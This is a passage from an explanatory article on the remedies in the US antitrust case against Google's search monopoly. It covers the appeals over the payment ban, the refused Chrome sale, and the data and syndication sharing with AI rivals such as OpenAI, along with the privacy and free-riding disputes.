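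The government argues that Mehta skipped the first step, which was to decide whether his order would restore competition without a payment ban. It says he also didn't explain what would remove Apple's incentive to stay out of search, or how the order would deny Google the extra revenue it had gained illegally. It adds that harm to browser and phone makers arises in other markets, and that a court cannot sacrifice competition in search to help them.

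The government also points out that the Allcott study did not estimate the long-term benefits of more competition. It argues that if short-term inconvenience could defeat a remedy, the most successful monopolists would face the weakest remedies. Their products would be the hardest to give up, partly because of their illegal conduct, and other businesses would depend on their payments.

Mehta's reasoning has a gap, because he explained why a ban was risky much more fully than why the remaining remedies would be enough. But he had precedent for weighing the risks. The same appeals court set limits on remedies in its 2001 Microsoft decision, and in 2004 it warned against provisions that were very likely to harm consumers. The government replies that *Ginsburg v. InBev*, another case Mehta cited for balancing, was a private lawsuit whose plaintiffs wanted more relief after the government had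 already obtained a divestiture.

Google first disputes that the payments were illegal. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the company's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue. When the company appealed, Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland wrote in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) that the 2024 ruling discounted the browser makers' testimony about quality and failed to account for competition from "well-funded start-ups".

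If Google wins on that point, the question of a payment ban no longer arises. But its argument does not directly address the government's claim about the proper order of analysis. Mehta objected to what Google required in return for its payments, even if it had the best search engine and offered the most money. On appeal, the government argues that he then failed to consider whether removing those requirements, together with the other remedies, would be enough.

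The government asks only that the appeals court send the payment ban back to Mehta so that he can apply what the government considers the right test. He might still find that the ban fails it. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026) goes further and asks for instructions to prohibit payment for default placement. Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and Motorola, whose executives gave evidence about the payments, have also filed briefs with the appeals court.

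The government is unwilling to rely on Mehta's offer to look again later because it says chatbots threaten Google now. It argues that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits against them. The parties also disagree about what would justify modifying the judgment. Google has argued that circumstances would have to change, while the plaintiffs say a continued lack of competition would be enough. Mehta left the question open.

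### Chrome, self-preferencing and publishers

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome, whose default setting accounts for about 20% of US searches, so that a rival could use the browser to reach people. Chipty estimated that a sale would move 7% of the market from Google to its competitors. Mehta called a sale a "poor fit", citing the missing causal link and noting that the plaintiffs had never alleged that making Google the default in its own browser was illegal. He also refused to order a possible later sale of Android, Google's phone operating system, a proposal that even Chipty thought seemed to go too far. The federal government's cross-appeal seeks neither sale.

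Keeping Chrome gives Google a way to promote Gemini without a contract. The plaintiffs pointed to a shortcut in Chrome's address bar that sends questions to Gemini, and to Google's choice of Gemini as the browser's main AI agent. They proposed a broad ban on self-preferencing, which is when a company uses one of its products to favour another.

Mehta replied that this was how the AI business normally worked. Meta offers its AI through Instagram and WhatsApp, Microsoft puts Copilot in its Edge browser, xAI offers Grok through X, and Perplexity has launched a browser with its own answer engine. He did not want to deny Google a method its competitors all used. The comparison is only partly convincing, since no court had found that any of those companies illegally maintained a search monopoly, and antitrust law sometimes forbids a monopolist to do what smaller companies may do. But the evidence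 also contradicted the plaintiffs' fear that AICore, the Android software that runs Gemini Nano, would block other companies' models from the specialized chips in a phone.

The remaining dispute concerned the websites whose material AI products use. A Google setting called Google Extended lets publishers stop Google from using their pages to train its foundation models or to ground answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI. At the time of the hearing, it did not let them keep their pages out of AI Overviews or stop Google from using them to fine-tune the models in Search. A newspaper that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to stop Google from crawling its site, and so risked disappearing from search results.

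The plaintiffs wanted Google to offer publishers a separate choice for each product. Mehta recognized the publishers' difficulty but refused to order this, because no publisher had testified and Google's violation concerned its contracts with distributors. He also rejected a ban on exclusive content deals because the plaintiffs had not identified any. Google's economist testified that among publishers and AI companies "everybody's working with everybody else".

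## What must Google share with AI companies?

OpenAI asked Google for search results to ground ChatGPT's answers, and Google declined. Google grounds its Gemini models with an internal system called FastSearch. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that Google's results would immediately improve ChatGPT's answers about current events and let the company work on what set its product apart.

Other companies could buy grounding, which bases an AI model's answers on search results, through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI. But Google did not give these customers its ranked results, and it could refuse to serve them.

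The final judgment requires Google to give any company approved as a Qualified Competitor search results and some of the data behind its search engine. Judge Mehta thought this sharing was all the more necessary because he had refused to ban Google's payments for default placement. Rivals would still have to bid against Google for that placement, so they would need better products, and he doubted they could build them without more scale.

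### Who can qualify

Under the plaintiffs' draft, Google would have shared only with companies that had a plan to invest and compete "in" the markets for general search or search text ads. A chatbot developer could have failed that test, since a chatbot is not a general search engine. Mehta changed the wording to "in or with" and included AI products in the definition of a competitor, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity can apply.

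An applicant must also meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, and pose no risk to US national security. The national security condition could be an obstacle for a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

Google wanted every company to prove each year that it still qualified. Its lawyer warned that a company might abandon its plan to compete and become a "white label" for Google, selling Google's results under another name. The plaintiffs called the yearly check red tape and preferred audits. In his December 2025 opinion, Judge Amit Mehta sided with Google, because the harm would probably have happened before anyone had a reason to order an audit. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew without trouble.

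The plaintiffs decide which companies qualify, in consultation with a Technical Committee, a body of experts that helps them enforce the judgment. The committee also advises on privacy safeguards and audits how much companies use Google's results. Google had wanted the court to make most decisions about who qualified. It did not get that, but it did get a broad right to object to how the plaintiffs and the committee carry out the judgment. Both sides promised to bring only the most important conflicts to the judge, who wrote that he was "skeptical" of that promise.

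### What Google has to hand over

The plaintiffs asked for seven kinds of data or service, and Mehta granted four of them in narrower form.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | What Google must provide | How often or how long | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index data | Web addresses and basic facts about each page | Once, when a company qualifies | Marginal cost |
| The Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Nothing | – | – |
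| Records of searches and clicks | The user data behind two ranking systems | At least twice, up to a cap set by the court | Marginal cost |
| User data for training generative AI | Nothing | – | – |
| Data behind Google's search ads | Nothing | – | – |
| Live search results | Ranked web results and some extra features | Five years | Terms no worse than any other customer's |
| Live text ads | The types Google already supplies to other sites | Five years | Terms no worse than any other customer's |

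Marginal cost here means what Google spends to collect the data and deliver it to one more company.

Witnesses described an 80–20 problem in building a search index. A company can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the other 20% are "long-tail" queries, which few people ask and which depend on obscure pages the company may not know exist. For example, if someone asks a chatbot who repairs old accordions near Duluth, Minnesota, the answer may be on a small workshop's website. OpenAI's initial goal was to answer 80% of its search traffic from its own index.

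The index data would help OpenAI find the workshop's page. For each page in its web index, Google must supply the address, a note of any duplicates, the dates when it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score, and the type of device the page suits. A rival can use this information to decide which pages its crawler, the software that visits and copies web pages, should visit and how often. The rival still has to fetch the pages itself because Google does not hand over their contents, so the address will not help much if the workshop's website blocks the crawler.

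Eddy Cue of Apple thought that AI companies already had good language models and that only weak search indexes kept them from competing with Google to be Safari's default search engine. But a Perplexity executive testified that his company had built its index for $10 million and was approaching the point where adding pages brings little benefit.

The plaintiffs had also asked for every ranking signal that relied "in any part" on user data. Mehta compared such a signal to a pyramid in which one block of user data at the bottom would have forced Google to hand over everything its engineers had built on top. He therefore excluded the scores for a page's quality and popularity from what Google must share. Google derives most of the quality score from the page itself and links to it, and the plaintiffs had shown too little about how Google calculates the popularity score.

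The plaintiffs also wanted repeated disclosures. Mehta thought one was enough, because a company that knows how often Google visits a page can keep its own copy up to date. He accepted marginal cost as the price because no market for this data seemed to exist, and he did not want to invent a price. Google had once shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan.

Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that can supply facts such as a business's opening hours, holds five billion entries and 500 billion connections between them. Google builds it from data feeds, web pages and information that businesses submit, and hardly at all from searches. The plaintiffs argued that publishers and businesses gave Google this information because it had so many users. Mehta found the link between the information and Google's illegal contracts too remote to justify making Google share it. He accepted that some websites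 let Google crawl them while blocking AI developers, but the plaintiffs had not shown how common this was.

### Does Google's search data improve its AI?

Once a developer has found the workshop's page, it needs to know whether the page answers the question, and clicks can help. If people who searched for similar words chose that page and stayed there, a search engine can learn to rank it above pages that sell new accordions.

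Google records this behaviour in Glue, which one witness called a "super query log". Glue covers the words of each query, the user's location and device, the results Google showed, and what the user did next. Its main component uses 13 months of data, and Bing would take more than 17 years to collect the same amount. RankEmbed, a ranking model that is particularly good at unusual queries, uses a much smaller sample of search logs along with scores from human raters. Google must share the user data behind both systems, but not the models, the ranking signals or the raters' scores.

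A third request covered user data for training the generative AI models in Search, and arguably in the Gemini app. Mehta refused it because there was little evidence that such data improved Google's AI. Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on searches and clicks, having considered it and decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. It does use what it calls "Search data" to fine-tune a model that writes AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs never established what that data was, how much Google used or how much it mattered. They also did not show that Google's extra user data made its AI answers better than its competitors'.

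Despite that finding, search data could still improve AI answers more directly, through grounding. Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which relies mainly on RankEmbed, a model trained partly on search logs. Gemini therefore benefits from user data even if Google doesn't train Gemini on it. Mehta accepted that good grounding needs good search. But the plaintiffs' expert testified only that a better index should logically lead to better answers, and offered no opinion on whether Google's AI products were superior.

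A company that receives the search and click data may apparently use it to train its own models. The licence in the judgment restricts the data to the "exclusive purpose" of serving users through a search engine, search text ads or a generative AI product. The plaintiffs feared this would prevent companies from using the data to improve their algorithms, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said they could do so as long as the goal was a competitive product. Companies may not sell the data or share it with a partner unless the Technical Committee or the court agrees.

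Google objected that a rival could fine-tune a language model on this data until it reproduced Google's rankings. James Allan, the computer scientist who gave this evidence for Google, acknowledged that he had tested whether rivals could improve, not whether they could match Google. Mehta answered that the purpose of the remedy was to help rivals improve. Some of the copying Allan described also depended on the quality and popularity scores, which Google no longer has to share.

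The privacy objection is harder to meet. Experts for both sides agreed that the raw data would expose people even without their names. For example, a search about a rare illness might identify someone who lives in a small town. The experts also agreed that Google could safely share some of the data after changing it. One method, k-anonymity, withholds a record unless enough other people's records look the same. Google's own privacy filters removed 99% of queries from the data it had to share under European law.

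The question about accordions would probably be among the first removed. Another witness said that without rare queries, the data was "not terribly useful" to a search engine, so a strict filter could remove much of its value. Mehta cited the loss of detail as a reason not to worry about copying. He left it to the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee to balance the safeguards against the data's usefulness. Once they do, Google has up to six months to put the safeguards into effect.

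Even unfiltered data might not change the market much. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on results from 23.5% to 24.8%, and would shift market share by roughly one percent. But they studied only desktop search, where Bing was already close to Google in quality. Their estimates are a poor guide to phones, where Bing is much weaker, or to chatbots.

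### Buying Google's answers

Under the judgment's syndication terms, a chatbot with no good page about accordion repair could send the query to Google. Google would return ranked web results and whatever local listings, maps and other features it already supplies to other customers, and the chatbot could write its answer from them. Syndication is the closest thing in the judgment to what OpenAI originally asked for.

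Mehta saw syndication as a "bridge" for companies still building their own indexes, so he limited it to five years instead of the ten the plaintiffs had asked for. He chose five partly because Turley said he would want to rethink OpenAI's strategy if it had no good index within that time. A licence signed late in the judgment's six-year term still runs for the full five years.

In the first year, a company may use Google's results for up to 40% of its annual US queries, and the share must then fall. The figure comes from the study by Allcott and colleagues, in which rare queries made up about 39% of Bing's desktop searches. For a chatbot, the effect of the limit depends heavily on what counts as a query, which Mehta left to be decided later. If requests that need no web search, such as debugging code, count towards the total, 40% might cover nearly every question that does need one.

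The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell the results at marginal cost. Brave, a small company that sells results from its own search index, warned the court that nobody could compete with Google at that price. Mehta agreed and instead required terms no worse than any other customer's. Google objected that some customers got discounts because they also showed its ads. Mehta thought few companies would take Google's results without its ads. That may be true of search engines, but it is less certain for chatbots, since some, like Gemini at the time, carried no ads.

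The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with Google that companies may not use syndicated results to train language models. The judgment also bars companies from reselling the results and lets Google apply its usual bans on scraping and indexing them.

Grounding appears to be allowed. Google's draft would have let companies use the results only for display to the person who asked the question. Mehta left that restriction out and wrote approvingly of OpenAI's wish to avoid a page of ten blue links. But the syndication terms do not mention grounding by name. Google may also impose restrictions that are no stricter than the least restrictive terms in any of its current agreements, and these could still limit how a chatbot uses the results.

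Queries must come from "human end users", and Google need not answer synthetic ones, which Mehta described as made-up queries for testing and developing a search engine. When a person asks about accordions and the model rewrites the question as a search, the query still seems to come from a human. It is less clear whether that holds when an AI agent runs dozens of searches on its own after a single request.

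Google does not have to syndicate FastSearch, a tool for grounding AI answers in search results. Mehta reasoned that FastSearch results would not help search engines improve and that Google did not syndicate them to anyone. This reasoning is odd, because the remedy was also partly meant to help AI companies, which could use the tool for grounding. Ordinary search results are of higher quality, though, so those companies probably lose mainly speed. The plaintiffs never asked Mehta to bar Google from refusing customers on Vertex AI, and he did not.

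### Ads for a company without advertisers

The chatbot could also show a Google text ad, perhaps from an accordion dealer, and its company would share the revenue with Google if the user clicked on it. This would give a new company with few advertisers of its own some income to spend on search quality and distribution. Google must supply the ads for five years, with ordinary restrictions on how companies display them.

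Mehta refused to order Google to share the data behind its ads. The request included sensitive information from advertisers, such as whether a customer later bought something, and the plaintiffs had offered no specific testimony about the ad models they named. He also doubted that the data would help competition much. Advertisers had consistently split their spending about 90% to Google and 10% to Bing, which almost exactly matched the two companies' shares of search, so a rival would have to attract users before better ads could make much difference.

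The plaintiffs also wanted Google to sell ads at marginal cost if competition had not improved substantially after five years. Mehta refused because nobody would then buy ads from Microsoft, the only other supplier.

### Would sharing discourage investment?

Google's economists argued that the plaintiffs' proposals would make everyone less innovative. Kevin Murphy said Google would have less reason to improve its search engine if it had to keep passing the benefits to rivals, who could take a "shortcut" instead of developing something different. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, accepted that some companies might free-ride, but she expected most to invest in distinctive products because they would need to attract users and win distribution deals. She also thought stronger rivals would push Google to keep improving.

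The concern about free-riding explains many of the limits in the judgment, including the single copy of the index data and the shrinking allowance of search results. Mehta also relied on competition in AI, reasoning that Google could not risk cutting back on search when its chatbot and AI Overviews depended on it. This addresses Google's incentives well, but it does not show that rivals would invest. Brave is better evidence that they would, since it was serving all its results from its own index about two years after launching its search engine.

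### Disputes over carrying it out

The judgment left some of the most important details for later, including the privacy safeguards, the number of data releases and the rate at which the 40% allowance falls. It gave the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee 60 days from its effective date to draft a standard syndication licence, and six months to draft one for the data. Google has a right to be heard on both licences. In October 2026 Law360 reported that Google had accused the enforcers of trying to force unreasonable measures on it.

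The appeals could eliminate the sharing requirement. Mehta ordered sharing because Google's scale came partly from illegal contracts, and if the appeals court finds the contracts lawful, the order would lose that justification. Google's argument about ChatGPT's large market share is also relevant, because the judgment could give Google's data to the company that leads the chatbot market.

In 2004 the appeals court upheld an order that made Microsoft disclose technical information to help rival software work with Windows, but it also upheld the refusal to make Microsoft give away Internet Explorer's source code. Google told Mehta that the data sharing resembled the rejected source code proposal. He disagreed, because Google would keep its algorithms and ranking signals, and because the scale it had to share was directly connected to its violation. The federal appeals court in San Francisco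 has since approved a similar remedy against Google, requiring it to share the Play Store's app catalogue with rival stores.
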